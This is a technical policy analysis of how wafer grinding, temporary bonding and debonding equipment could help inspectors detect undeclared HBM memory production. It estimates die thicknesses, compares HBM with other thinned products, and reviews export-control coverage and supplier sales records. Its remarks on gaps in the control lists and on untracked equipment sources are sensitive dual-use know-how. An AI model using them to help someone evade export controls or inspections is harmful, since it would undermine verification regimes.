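The vias that an inspector would count under a microscope are hidden until grinding removes the silicon behind them, which is about 95% of an HBM wafer. Anyone with access to the wafer can then measure the thickness and flatness of the remaining silicon and the smoothness of its back. An infrared gauge can do much of this in seconds without touching the wafer. Thickness alone doesn't identify an HBM wafer, however, because flash memory dies are about as thin and some power chips are now thinner. The copper on the back of the wafer is stronger evidence.

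### How a grinder takes a wafer down

A flat disc of porous ceramic, called a chuck, holds the wafer face down by suction and spins it. A cup-shaped wheel with blocks of diamond grit around its rim spins above the wafer and moves slowly down into it. The rim passes over the wafer's centre, so every point on the wafer passes under the diamond on each turn. If wafers come out domed or dished, the operator tilts the chuck or the wheel slightly to correct the shape.

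A coarse wheel removes most of the silicon, commonly at several microns per second, and a fine wheel removes the last few tens of microns much more slowly. The diamond grit in the wheels cuts silicon by cracking it, and some of the cracks run below the surface. As a rule of thumb, they go ten microns or more deep after a coarse wheel and a micron or less after a fine one. A thick chip tolerates these cracks, but they can start a break in a die 30 µm thick, so the maker removes the damaged layer by polishing or etching, a step called stress relief. A table in *Through Silicon Vias as Enablers for 3D Systems* (2008) gives early recipes. For a wafer of about 300 µm, it lists coarse grinding and suggests a stress-relief etch. For 100 µm, it lists fine grinding and the etch as well.

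Each step also leaves the wafer flatter. Engineers measure flatness as total thickness variation (TTV), the difference between a wafer's thickest and thinnest points. Mattias Nestler of the equipment maker scia Systems told Semiconductor Engineering that grinding leaves a variation of several microns, polishing several hundred nanometres, and plasma etching 10 to 100 nanometres. An ion beam, which trims the wafer spot by spot, can reduce a variation of 250 nanometres to 25.

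Before grinding, a saw or wheel cuts a step into the wafer's rim. Thomas Rapps of Suss, which makes bonding equipment, says the step must be at least as deep as the final wafer is thick. The depth of the step is therefore an upper limit on the planned thickness, so a wafer with a 50 µm step is not meant to become a 100 µm interposer.

Some factories cut the wafer into dies before they finish grinding it. A saw cuts grooves partway through from the front, and grinding the back down to the grooves separates the dies. In a newer version, called SDBG, a laser focused inside the silicon weakens it along each cutting line, and grinding spreads the resulting cracks. *Laser Saw Shipments Exceed 4,000 Units* (2026), a notice from DISCO, a Japanese maker of grinders and saws, links SDBG to "ultra-thinned memory devices".

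Dicing before grinding, which leaves the wafer separated into dies once it is thinned, suits ordinary memory better than HBM. An HBM wafer needs etching, film deposition and plating on its back after grinding, and a factory can't easily do those on a wafer that is already in pieces. Flash memory and the DRAM in phones need only a smooth back and a film of adhesive. A site that grinds all its memory this way is probably not finishing HBM core dies, although it might be making top dies for HBM stacks if the maker leaves the vias out of those.

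### Stopping above the copper

In most products, grinding a few microns too deep ruins only that wafer, but when the wafer contains buried copper vias, the same mistake can ruin later wafers too. Rick Reed of Amkor explains that copper diffuses quickly through silicon and makes the circuits leak current. Copper also sticks to the grinding wheel, which spreads it to later wafers.

The grinder must therefore stop above the deepest via, and several errors make that hard. The chuck holds the carrier rather than the wafer, and the wheel cuts parallel to the chuck. Where the adhesive between carrier and wafer is 2 µm too thick, the wafer sits 2 µm too high and comes out 2 µm too thin. Reed says that the best glass carriers vary by about 1 µm and that the adhesive adds a couple of microns. Grinding adds about 2 µm and the later dry etch a little more, which brings the total to roughly 5 µm.

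He advises stopping within 10 µm of the via bottoms. Suppose the grinder is set to leave 10 µm of silicon over an average via. If errors remove an extra 5 µm at the worst spot, and the deepest via there reaches 1.5 µm below the average, 3.5 µm of silicon still covers the copper. With the same errors and via depth, a grinder set to leave 5 µm would hit the copper.

Grinders can measure the silicon as they cut it, and Reed says this feedback makes extreme thinning more successful. A gauge that touches the top of the wafer measures the combined thickness of the carrier, glue and silicon, but an infrared sensor can measure the silicon alone because infrared light passes through it and reflects off both faces. With either tool, the operator also needs to know how deep the vias go to decide where to stop. The first step on Reed's list is to map the via depths after the deep etch.

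That map could be useful to an inspector. Wafers for flash memory or power devices have no buried vias, so a factory that makes only those products has no reason to measure via depth and pass the results to its grinders. If a grinder's recipes use such a map, the site thins wafers with vias. The site could delete the records, but it would still need to make a new map for each new product.

The factory then does the reveal etch, deposits the insulating film, polishes the wafer a second time and adds contacts to the back. In *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021), researchers built test stacks that imitate HBM. They thinned the wafers to 50 µm on carriers and plated copper pads on the thinned side. The next die's solder bumps land on these pads, so a finished HBM wafer has contacts on both faces.

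### How thick a core die can be

HBM stacks have a height limit because they share a cooling plate with the processor. Jaesik Lee, who runs package engineering at SK Hynix's American arm, explained this at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Before the plate goes on, the assembler grinds both the processor and the stacks back to bare silicon. Logic wafers are 775 µm thick, so a stack taller than that would stand above the processor. According to the market research firm TrendForce, the limit was 720 µm through HBM3E and is 775 µm for HBM4 stacks of both 12 and 16 core dies.

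The limit can be turned into an estimate of core-die thickness. Let H be the height of the stack, B the thickness of the base die, T that of the top die, g the gap that each solder joint takes up, and N the number of core dies. There is one gap under each core die, so the thickness t of the other core dies is

t = (H − B − T − N × g) ÷ (N − 1)

Makers don't usually publish B, T and g, but measurements give a range. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) reports X-ray measurements of HBM2 stacks taken from an ordinary graphics card. The base die was about 150 µm thick, the top die about 120 µm and the other three core dies about 75 µm. Taller stacks have less room to spare, so those figures are a reasonable upper limit for the base and top dies. A 50 µm base die, as in the 2021 test stacks, and a top die as thin as the other core dies can serve as a lower limit.

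The gaps between dies are harder to determine. The table assumes 20 µm for stacks of 8 and 12 core dies, and 10 µm for stacks of 16 because SK Hynix says it halved the gap for its 16-die design.

| Stack | Height (µm) | Core die, thick base and top (µm) | Core die, thin base and top (µm) | Reported core die (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 core dies, HBM3 | 720 | 41 | 64 | about 50, implied |
| 12 core dies, HBM3 | 720 | 19 | 36 | about 30 |
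| 12 core dies, HBM4 | 775 | 24 | 40 | none |
| 16 core dies, HBM4 | 775 | 23 | 35 | "around 50" |

The 30 µm figure comes from KED Global's *SK Hynix unveils industry's slimmest 12-layer, 24 GB HBM3 chip*, a Korean news report. SK hynix says these dies are 40% thinner than those in its 8-layer product of the same height, which implies about 50 µm for the older dies. Both figures fall inside the calculated ranges.

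Tom's Hardware's figure of around 50 µm for the core dies in a 16-die stack can't be right, because sixteen such dies would be 800 µm thick without the base die or joints. The same article mentions that dies thinner than 50 µm are difficult to control. The figure may be an approximate thickness for a die and its joint together.

SK Hynix's own comparisons give a better check on die thickness. According to TecnoAndroid's *SK Hynix HBM4* (2026), an Italian report on Lee's talk, hybrid bonding would allow a core die 24% thicker. ServeTheHome, a server hardware site, adds that the comparison assumes a fixed stack height. Hybrid bonding leaves almost no gap between dies, so the extra silicon must roughly fill the space now taken by solder joints. If both stacks have 16 dies and are 775 µm tall, today's solder-joined core dies are 27 to 37 µm thick and the gaps are 6 to 9 µm. An and Zhao's ratio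 of 1/25th, applied to a full 775 µm wafer, gives 31 µm. Together, these estimates suggest that core dies in the newest stacks are roughly 25 to 35 µm thick.

This lowers the earlier estimate of the vias' aspect ratio, which was based on the 45 µm layer height and so included the joint. A via has to be only slightly deeper than the finished silicon, so one 5 µm wide would have an aspect ratio of about 5 to 8 instead of 9. Vias in the newest stacks would fall further short of the American 10:1 threshold, unless their makers narrow them to 3 or 4 µm.

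Core dies may not get much thinner, because the HBM height limit may rise. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reports industry discussions of raising it to between 825 and more than 900 µm for products with as many as 20 core dies. According to TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026), the change would begin with HBM4E. A 900 µm stack of 20 dies with 10 µm gaps would leave 23 to 33 µm per die, about the same as today.

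The height limit also restricts how much die thickness can vary. If all sixteen dies were 2 µm too thick, the stack would grow by 32 µm, about the thickness of one die. An HBM maker therefore has to control average thickness from wafer to wafer as well as variation within each wafer.

### Other products as thin as memory

The table below compares HBM with other thinned products. The interposer and Infineon thicknesses are published, the HBM thickness is calculated, and the other figures are rough values that engineers commonly quote.

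| Product | Final silicon (µm) | TTV | Wafer (mm) | Back of the wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM core die, 12 or 16 high | about 20 to 40 | a few µm or less | 300 | Copper via ends and pads |
| Silicon interposer | about 100 | a few µm | 300 | Copper via ends, wiring and bumps |
| 3D NAND flash die | 25 to 50 | a few µm | 300 | Smooth silicon and adhesive film |
| Insulated-gate power transistor | 60 to 120 | a few µm | 200 or 300 | Implanted layers under a sheet of metal |
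| Infineon power transistor | 20 | not published | 300 | Probably a sheet of metal |
| Back-illuminated image sensor | 3 to 6 | well under 1 µm | mostly 300 | Colour filters and tiny lenses |
| Logic with back-side power | under 1 | tens of nm | 300 | Several layers of copper wiring |

Flash memory is the closest match to HBM. Flash makers also stack 8 or 16 thin dies in one package, so they have the same reason to grind wafers to about 30 µm. Thickness, flatness and wafer diameter together therefore wouldn't distinguish a flash wafer from an HBM wafer. Flash wafers usually don't need through-silicon vias, though, because the dies are connected with wires along one edge.

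Image sensors and logic with back-side power are thinned much further. In a back-illuminated sensor, light enters through the back, and the silicon has to be thin enough for the charge the light releases to reach the right pixel. Logic makers who put the power wiring on the back remove nearly all the silicon to reach the transistors. Both kinds of maker bond the wafer permanently to a second wafer before thinning it. The bonded pair is about as thick as an ordinary wafer, so an inspector would have to measure the thin layer separately.

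Insulated-gate bipolar transistors (IGBTs), the switches in electric cars and trains, need roughly 10 µm of thickness for every 100 volts they must withstand, so few are nearly as thin as HBM dies. Many power-device makers also grind only the middle of the wafer, leaving a thick ring a few millimetres wide around the edge so that the wafer can support itself without a carrier. HBM makers trim the edge instead. Finding only ringed wafers at a site would be good evidence that the site was not thinning HBM.

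A 300 mm wafer that is thinner than 50 µm and not permanently bonded to another wafer is not necessarily memory, although IGBTs might suggest otherwise. On 29 October 2024, the German power-chip maker Infineon (2024) announced 300 mm silicon power wafers 20 µm thick, compared with 40 to 60 µm for the best existing ones. These wafers are thinner than the calculated thickness of the core dies in a 16-die HBM stack.

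The wafers carry trench MOSFETs, transistors in which current flows vertically through the silicon. Halving the thickness halves the resistance of the silicon underneath the transistors, and Infineon says this cuts losses in a power system by more than 15%. The metal that holds the chip is thicker than the chip, so Infineon's engineers had to develop a new grinding method.

Infineon had already qualified the process and delivered chips to its first customers, in converters that lower a server's supply voltage to the level a processor needs. The company says the process fits into existing high-volume silicon lines, and it expects thin wafers to replace conventional ones in low-voltage power converters within three to four years. If that forecast holds, thin 300 mm wafers will be routine in one more industry by late 2028. Infineon also sells these converters for AI servers, so an inspector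 can't dismiss the plant as unrelated to AI.

The announcement is Infineon's own account, and the company claims the thinnest wafer only among power devices. But even if Infineon overstated its lead, 40 µm wafers were already within the normal range for power chips. A thickness threshold low enough to exclude all of them would also exclude most HBM.

### What the copper adds

The back of the wafer distinguishes these products better than its thickness does. Flash memory, IGBTs and vertical power transistors have no copper vias through the silicon. Some stacked image sensors do, but their vias pass through only a few microns of silicon. Silicon tens of microns thick with copper vias therefore narrows the possibilities to HBM, other stacked DRAM, interposers and stacked logic, as a reveal etcher does.

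Once an inspector has seen the vias, thickness can help distinguish an interposer from an HBM core die. Makers have demonstrated 5 µm by 55 µm vias for thinner interposers, but according to Semiconductor Engineering they are keeping the usual 100 µm thickness for now, with vias about 10 µm wide. That makes an interposer about three times as thick as an HBM core die, with vias about twice as wide. Via width alone would not distinguish an interposer from an older HBM product, because the vias in the HBM2 stacks that researchers X-rayed were also about 10 µm wide.

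Stacked logic is harder to distinguish from HBM, but the spacing of the contacts helps. Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* (2026) gives a pitch (the distance from the centre of one contact to the next) of 20 to 40 µm for microbumps and under 10 µm for hybrid bonding. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has reduced its hybrid-bonding pitch on logic from 9 to 6 µm. At present, a thin wafer with vias and contacts under 10 µm apart is more likely to be logic than memory. Some logic stacks also use microbumps, so a wider pitch is weaker evidence for HBM than a fine pitch is against it.

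Hardwareluxx's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a German report on the same SK Hynix talk, gives more than 20,000 vias for HBM4 on a footprint of 12.8 by 11 mm. If that is the count for a single die, the density is about 140 vias per square millimetre, which would distinguish HBM from the stacked server memory described earlier even if the dies were equally thin.

Finish is of limited help in identifying HBM. Hybrid bonding needs surfaces that vary by no more than about 0.2 nm, but Counterpoint explains that the microbumps still used in HBM tolerate uneven ones. A very fine finish on a wafer with vias therefore currently points to logic. Counterpoint expects SK Hynix to introduce HBM5 with hybrid bonding in 2029 or 2030, after which neither finish nor contact pitch would distinguish HBM from stacked logic.

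Thin wafers are stronger evidence of HBM production when they also have other HBM features, as the earlier example of 400 sites, two of which make undeclared HBM, shows. Suppose an inspector finds 300 mm wafers thinner than 40 µm at both HBM sites and at 40% of the others. About 159 innocent sites would then match, and the chance that any one matching site makes undeclared HBM would be about 1.2%. If the inspector also required the wafers to have copper vias and microbump pads, and only 1% of the other sites had such wafers, about four innocent sites would match and the chance would rise to about one in three. The percentages are invented, but the second test is stronger because power chips and flash memory need thin silicon and have no use for the vias.

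An outsider can also measure a finished stack without entering a factory. TechInsights' *Samsung 12Hi HBM from AMD MI350X Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) is a teardown of a stack of twelve DRAM dies on a base die, taken from a commercial accelerator. The analysts found that the DRAM dies were thinner than those in Samsung's HBM3. An inspectorate could build a reference collection from products like this and compare unknown dies with it. The inspectorate would still need a sample from the suspected site, or from an accelerator that might contain the site's memory.

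### Grinders on the export control lists

The December 2024 US rule added items for etching vias and for revealing them, the steps before and after thinning, but it appears to have added no grinders. A plausible reason is that a specification for grinding HBM wafers would also cover machines that makers of flash memory and power chips buy in large numbers.

Entry 3B991, the same loosely controlled entry that covers ordinary dry etchers, has long included some thinning equipment, namely machines specially designed to process the backs of wafers thinner than 100 µm and then separate the dies. Nearly every product in the comparison above is thinner than 100 µm, so the item is far too broad to identify HBM.

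The Bureau of Industry and Security marks some companies on its Entity List, a register of restricted buyers, as "Footnote 5" because they support advanced chipmaking in countries of concern. Exporters may need an American licence to send these companies foreign-made equipment from several control entries, including most of 3B991, if the equipment has a link to American technology. The Bureau tells exporters to treat even one integrated circuit inside a machine as a warning sign of that link, and any modern grinder contains many.

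But Japan, where DISCO is based, is among the exempt countries, so sales of Japanese grinders depend mostly on Japanese law. In July 2023, Japan added 23 types of chip-making equipment to its own export control list, covering cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and mask inspection. Grinding was not among them, though later amendments may have changed that. Unless it has been added, a treaty inspectorate could not rely on licence applications to track grinder sales and would have to get records from the makers or from customs data.

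## What temporary bonding and debonding machines show

A grinder can thin a 300 mm wafer to 30 µm, but a wafer that thin is too floppy for the machines that process its back. Temporary bonders attach it to a carrier for this work, and debonders remove it afterwards. These tools have fewer uses than grinders. Flash memory makers mostly don't need them, but interposer and fan-out packaging lines and some power chip makers do.

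### Why a thin wafer needs a carrier

A plate's resistance to bending varies with the cube of its thickness, so a wafer ground from 775 µm to 30 µm keeps about 1/17,000 of its stiffness. It keeps about 1/26 of its weight, and the two changes together make it sag about 670 times as far when a robot holds it by the rim. Simple plate theory gives a sag of just under 0.1 mm for the full-thickness wafer and more than 5 cm for the thinned one. The theory is inaccurate for such a large bend, but a robot couldn't handle a wafer that sagged even a small fraction as far.

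Deposited films make this worse. A stressed film on one face bends the wafer into a shallow bowl, and the curvature varies with the inverse square of the wafer's thickness. A film that bows a full-thickness wafer by 20 µm would tend to bow a 30 µm wafer by about 13 mm. Brewer Science, an American maker of bonding materials, warns that stress from thinning and later metal deposition can bow or break wafers thinner than 50 µm. Fraunhofer EMFT, a German research institute, says in its service description *Thin Silicon Wafer Processing* that it uses removable carriers for wafers from 10 µm to about 100 µm thick.

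Whether a thin wafer needs a carrier depends on how its back is processed. Plastic tape on the front gives a flash wafer enough support, because its back needs no hot processing. An HBM wafer has films deposited on its back in hot vacuum chambers, where ordinary tape would soften or give off gas.

### One cycle on a carrier

The cycle starts in a spin coater, which spreads liquid adhesive over the carrier. The device wafer often gets a much thinner release layer. An HBM wafer may already have microbumps on its front, so the adhesive has to flow around them and leave a level surface. After a bake, the bonder presses the two wafers together using heat or ultraviolet light. It does this in a vacuum because an air pocket left in the adhesive can start a crack once the silicon above it is thin.

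The bonded pair then goes through grinding, the reveal etch, film deposition and plating as if it were one thick wafer. Thomas Rapps of the German equipment maker SUSS told Semiconductor Engineering that temperature stability is the most important criterion in choosing an adhesive. Many materials survive 250 °C, which is usually enough for melting solder, but only a few survive 350 °C. If the bond fails during heating, the thin wafer can lift off the carrier and crack.

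After the debonder removes the carrier, a solvent dissolves the leftover adhesive. Paul Lindner of the Austrian equipment maker EV Group says this cleaning is sometimes slower than the release. The factory can clean the carrier elsewhere if the adhesive stays on it, but if the adhesive stays on the product, several cleaning chambers usually have to work in parallel to keep up with one debonder. Factories can typically reuse a carrier up to ten times.

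### How the carrier comes off

The oldest methods either soak the pair in solvent, which is slow, or heat it until the adhesive softens and the wafers slide apart. Sliding is cheap, but an adhesive that softens with heat can't hold a wafer through hot film deposition, and the deposited films add stress that can break the wafer. A mechanical debonder inserts a blade at the edge and separates the pair at room temperature, which is gentler than sliding but still bends the thin wafer.

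Laser debonders shine light through the carrier onto the release layer, which absorbs the energy and breaks down. An ultraviolet laser needs a glass carrier because silicon blocks ultraviolet light. EV Group says in its description of the EVG880 laser debonder that factory machines designed for silicon need costly upgrades to process glass. Its technology chief, Thomas Uhrmann, says glass also costs almost twice as much as silicon of equal flatness. An infrared laser can work through a silicon carrier. Combined with an inorganic release layer, it also avoids the limit of about 300 °C that applies to most organic adhesives.

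A newer method replaces the laser with a flash of broadband light. PulseForge, the American company that sells it, says it costs at least 40% less per wafer to run than laser debonding.

The table compares the methods. The last column is a judgement based on the other columns and on what makers recommend for 300 mm wafers about 50 µm thick or less.

| Release method | Carrier | Heat the bond survives | Stress at release | Suitability for HBM |
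|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and slide | Silicon or glass | Low | High | Poor |
| Mechanical peel | Silicon or glass | Often 250 °C, depending on adhesive | Moderate | Usable, riskier as dies get thinner |
| Ultraviolet laser | Glass | Usually below 300 °C | Low, though the pulse may require a shielding layer | Good |
| Infrared laser | Silicon (glass also works) | Above 900 °C with an inorganic layer | Low | Good, and suits factories built for silicon |
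| Light flash | Glass | Depends on adhesive | Low | Good, but newer |

An HBM line that joins its dies with solder has little use for a bond that survives 900 °C. That heat resistance is more useful to logic makers who want to build or attach new layers of transistors, so a high temperature rating on a debonder isn't evidence of memory production. An inspector would easily notice 300 mm glass carriers in a memory factory but could mistake a silicon carrier for a blank wafer.

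Semiconductor Engineering puts laser release at 20 to 30 wafers an hour, or 14,400 to 21,600 wafers in a 30-day month of non-stop running. Even at half that pace, one debonder could serve a line of 7,000 wafers per month, so a small undeclared line might leave only one debonder purchase to notice.

### From uneven glue to uneven dies

Since the grinder cuts parallel to its chuck, at any point on the wafer,

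silicon left = height of the cut above the chuck − carrier thickness − adhesive thickness

The grinder cuts at a nearly constant height, so with Reed's figures for the carrier and the adhesive, the silicon's thickness can vary by up to 3 µm before the grinder adds its own error. That is 3% of a 100 µm interposer but 10% of a 30 µm core die.

Most of the thickness difference is between dies. If the 3 µm built up evenly across a 300 mm wafer, the thickness would change by only about 0.13 µm along the 13 mm side of an HBM4 die. But dies from one edge of the wafer would be nearly 3 µm thicker than dies from the opposite edge, which matters when the maker stacks sixteen of them under a height limit.

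Lindner says makers usually can't easily correct uneven adhesive during grinding. Tilting the wheel can't remove an irregular pattern. HBM makers therefore have a strong reason to buy bonders that leave a very even layer, and the evenness of that layer may be the most useful specification for an inspector to check. But it has the same weakness as a thickness threshold, because a power-chip maker who grinds wafers to 20 µm on carriers would want the same evenness.

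### Who makes the machines

Two European companies claim to lead the market. EV Group calls itself the market and technology leader in wafer bonding in a statement carried by Semiconductor Digest (2025). SUSS wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it aims to defend a leading position in temporary bonding and debonding. Both target the HBM market. EV Group (2025) promoted its infrared release system for HBM and stacked DRAM at a trade fair in Seoul in February 2025. SUSS (2026) advertised "low-TTV temporary bonding & debonding" for next-generation HBM in Taipei in May 2026.

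SUSS's *Conference Call H1 2026* (2026) describes the buyers in unusual detail. The company's managers named no customers, but an investor asked about the three memory makers, two Korean and one American (Micron). SUSS has a strong share of the work for one Korean customer's HBM3E production, but that customer was placing no substantial orders. Chief executive Burkhardt Frick suggested the reasons were partly spare capacity and partly new processes for which SUSS had not yet qualified. The second Korean customer, long closed to SUSS, ordered one machine early in 2026. The non-Korean customer was short of floor space while it waited for a new site to open, so SUSS was helping it get more wafers out of its existing machines.

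The number of bonders is a poor guide to output. According to these answers, one customer had machines it could not fully use, while another was raising production with few new ones.

Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese equipment maker, also sells machines for both steps. Slides by its employee April Shuyan Zhang (2026) list the Synapse V temporary bonder and the Synapse Z Plus debonder beside a permanent wafer bonder. Zhang presents all three as tools for three-dimensional integration, a much wider field than HBM.

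Chinese suppliers are entering the market too. The stockbroker's note *化学清洗机、键合机加速国产化，2025 年签单提速* (2026) reports that temporary bonders from Kingsemi, a Chinese equipment maker, have reached volume production. It describes Kingsemi's automatic bonders and debonders as mainly for chiplets (small dies combined in one package) and lists HBM as one of several applications. *上海光键半导体设备有限公司*, an entry in the directory of the equipment industry association SEMI, describes a Shanghai firm founded in 2023 that offers automatic temporary bonders and debonders as well as hybrid bonders. Neither source tests how well the machines work, but if they work well enough, a Chinese memory maker could equip a line with them, and Austria, Germany and Japan would have no sale to report.

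### Who else uses carriers

Interposer makers most closely resemble HBM makers because their process is nearly the same. Fan-out packaging, in which the maker embeds dies in a plastic disc and adds wiring that spreads beyond their edges, is a larger complication. Makers often build these packages on a carrier because the plastic warps. The Kingsemi note lists fan-out, interposer packages and HBM as uses for the same machines. Photonics Online (2025) reports a similar range of uses for the flash-lamp process that PulseForge offers with Resonac, a Japanese materials company.

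Power-chip makers use carriers when putting metal on the back of a fragile wafer. PulseForge lists makers of IGBTs and silicon carbide power devices among its customers, along with HBM makers. Companies that make radio chips and lasers from compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide have a similar need because those materials are more brittle than silicon. Fraunhofer ENAS's *Temporary wafer bonding for MEMS devices* describes the same technique for thinning sensor wafers before stacking them on circuits.

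Wafer diameter rules out many of these users, as it does many owners of etchers, but fan-out and interposer lines would remain. 300 mm power-chip lines like Infineon's might also remain, unless they support their wafers with a thick rim instead of temporary bonding.

### Image sensors and permanent bonds

Back-illuminated image sensors are made with permanently bonded wafers, so they are a useful test of whether a factory's bonding machines can explain why it owns grinders. In *混合键合设备*, a Chinese brokerage report on bonding equipment, 刘 and 李 (2026) describe permanent hybrid bonding as mature in flash memory and in image sensors, where it has replaced through-silicon vias.

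A site with grinders and permanent wafer bonders but no debonders looks like a sensor factory, and it could not finish today's HBM core dies in any quantity. A site with temporary bonders, debonders and grinders doesn't look like an ordinary sensor factory. A permanent bonder at that site would not count against HBM, because one company can make several products. Samsung, for example, makes image sensors, flash memory and HBM.

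Some specialised sensors do need a temporary carrier because the maker thins the sensor or its circuit wafer separately before stacking them, as Fraunhofer ENAS describes for MEMS. A sensor maker that does its own packaging may also want a carrier for putting contacts on the back of a thin wafer. These cases seem uncommon in mass-produced camera sensors, though no published count seems to exist.

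Debonders are better evidence than bonders. A permanent bonder can also press two wafers together under heat and vacuum, so a firm might adapt one for temporary use, at least in small volumes. SUSS's *Half-yearly financial report 2026* (2026) combines temporary and permanent bonders in one product line, so its sales figures don't separate them. Only a maker that intends to take its wafers apart needs a debonder. If the debonder uses a laser, the inspector still has to check what it separates, because makers of LEDs and flexible displays also use lasers to lift thin layers off glass or sapphire.

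### Compared with the etcher and the grinder

A 300 mm debonder is a stronger sign of HBM than a grinder, because flash memory, ordinary DRAM and image sensor lines all use grinders but rarely use debonders. It is probably also a stronger sign than a deep etcher of unknown specification, which could belong to a sensor or power-chip line. But it is a weaker sign than a reveal etcher, because fan-out and power-chip makers also use carriers but have no buried copper to expose.

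Suppose one in 1,000 sites with 300 mm grinders makes undeclared HBM. If every HBM site owns a debonder and one in five of the others does, finding a debonder raises the probability from 0.1% to about 0.5%. The one-in-five share is invented. A lower share would make a debonder stronger evidence, but the real share is likely to rise, because demand for AI chips is quickly expanding fan-out and interposer lines, which also use debonders.

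### Whether hybrid bonding removes the carrier

Hybrid bonding could weaken this signature, depending on what the maker bonds. In the die-to-wafer version, the maker stacks finished dies one at a time, as today, so the wafers they come from still need carriers. EV Group (2026) says this version enables HBM stacks.

The wafer-to-wafer version can do without temporary carriers because the growing stack supports each new layer. The maker bonds a full-thickness DRAM wafer face down onto the base wafer, grinds it thin in place, finishes its back and bonds the next wafer on top. After sixteen layers of 30 µm, the stack is nearly half a millimetre thick and could in principle support itself while the maker thins the base wafer from below. Such a line would need permanent bonders and grinders, as an image-sensor factory does, but no debonders, so the rule about debonders would fail.

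Yield is the main obstacle, because a maker that bonds whole wafers can't leave out the bad dies. If 95% of the dies on each wafer worked and failures were independent, only 44% of sixteen-die stacks would have no bad dies. If 99% worked, about 85% would. Spare circuits that replace faulty ones would help, but the maker would still lose good dies bonded to bad ones. Stacking individual dies avoids much of this loss, because the maker can test them first.

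SUSS nevertheless offers wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding for future HBM alongside its temporary bonders, and 刘 and 李 expect HBM5 to use hybrid bonding for stacks of twenty dies. An inspectorate should therefore find out which bonding method each producer adopts.

Some hybrid bonding flows still use temporary carriers, however. EV Group (2026) sells its infrared release for moving ultra-thin layers from silicon carriers onto other wafers, for uses that include stacked logic. Tokyo Electron has developed a laser process that could replace some grinding. According to Abachy's *TEL introduces extreme laser lift technology*, the laser separates the top silicon substrate from the bottom one after permanent bonding. A future production line might therefore have far fewer grinders, and a laser separation tool that isn't used with temporary carriers.

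### What the control lists cover

The December 2024 US control list (Federal Register, 2024) names HBM, via etchers and reveal etchers, but not temporary bonders or debonders. The nearest item, in entry 3B991, covers processing the backs of thin wafers "and the subsequent separation thereof". That phrase most naturally means cutting the wafer into dies, but an official could read it as separating the wafer from its carrier, which would include debonders. Temporary bonders fit the entry less easily because they handle the wafer before thinning. Either way, the entry is only loosely controlled. Later amendments may have changed the wording.

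Most sales probably leave no licence application with the makers' own governments for a treaty body to examine. The equipment that Japan added to its export control list in July 2023 did not include bonding tools. EV Group and SUSS export under European Union rules, and the Union's common control list does not appear to name temporary bonders either. A treaty body would therefore have to ask the makers for their order books or look for the shipments in customs data.

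## What orders, shipments and customs records show

Every sale of a grinder or a temporary bonder produces paperwork, even when it needs no export licence. The maker keeps an order file and later a service file, customs officers in the exporting and importing countries receive a declaration, and a publicly traded maker includes the sale in its quarterly results. Those results are public, but usually only the maker has the details an inspector would want.

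### How finely each record separates tool, buyer and use

| Record | Tool | Buyer | Use | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published company results | Broad family, such as grinders | Country or region | Broad market, such as integrated circuits | Public |
| Import statistics | Tariff code covering many machines | None, or the importer's province or city | None | Public |
| Single customs declaration | Short description, price, weight | Importer, possibly a trader | Rarely | Customs authority |
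| Licence application | Exact item and quantity | Consignees and end user | As the applicant states it | Licensing government |
| Resale record | Model, serial number, age | Next owner, often a dealer | None | Seller and dealer |
| Supplier's order and service file | Model, options, serial number | Customer and delivery address | Often the actual process | Maker |

Export licence applications are the most useful government records. An American application lists the item, its price, each consignee, the end user and the intended use. But the buyer states the intended use, and a buyer hiding an HBM production line would lie about it. American law also keeps applications confidential, so a treaty would have to provide for sharing them.

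Resale is harder to follow because the machines last a long time. DISCO introduced the DFG8560, a grinder for wafers up to 300 mm, in 2000 and still listed it in a technical briefing in December 2025. A dealer's invoice for a used one would give the model and serial number, but the next owner might be another dealer. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix were storing used machines instead of selling them, for fear of breaching American export rules. Some makers of precision metal-cutting tools fit a sensor that locks the machine if someone moves it, until the maker's engineer resets it. A treaty could require the same kind of sensor on 300 mm debonders.

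### What DISCO publishes

DISCO is a good test of how much an outsider can learn from published accounts, because it is by far the largest maker of wafer grinders and dicing saws and breaks down its sales in more detail than most equipment makers. Morningstar's *Disco Corp* estimates that it had 60–70% of that market in 2025.

In October to December 2025, DISCO shipped goods worth ¥113.6 billion, according to DISCO's *FY2025 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2026). Grinders made up 30% of that and dicing saws 28%, or about ¥34 billion and ¥32 billion. The rest was mostly consumables, spare parts and services. DISCO also splits the shipments of each machine family by application:

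| Application | Grinders, Oct–Dec 2024 | Grinders, Oct–Dec 2025 | Dicing saws, Oct–Dec 2024 | Dicing saws, Oct–Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 62% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Other semiconductors, mainly power devices | 19% | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| Optical semiconductors | 8% | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| Wafer manufacturing | 9% | 10% | none listed | none listed |
| Package cutting | none listed | none listed | 6% | 8% |
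| Outside semiconductors | 3% | 6% | 7% | 11% |

Grinder shipments rose 16% over the year, which DISCO attributes to integrated circuits, "mainly for generative AI". Dicing saw shipments fell 12%, mainly because makers of power devices bought fewer. Power devices then recovered somewhat, and DISCO names them among the reasons that shipments of both tools grew between the third and fourth calendar quarters of 2025. In its *Top Message* to investors, DISCO's management links the weak demand for power devices to slower growth in electric cars.

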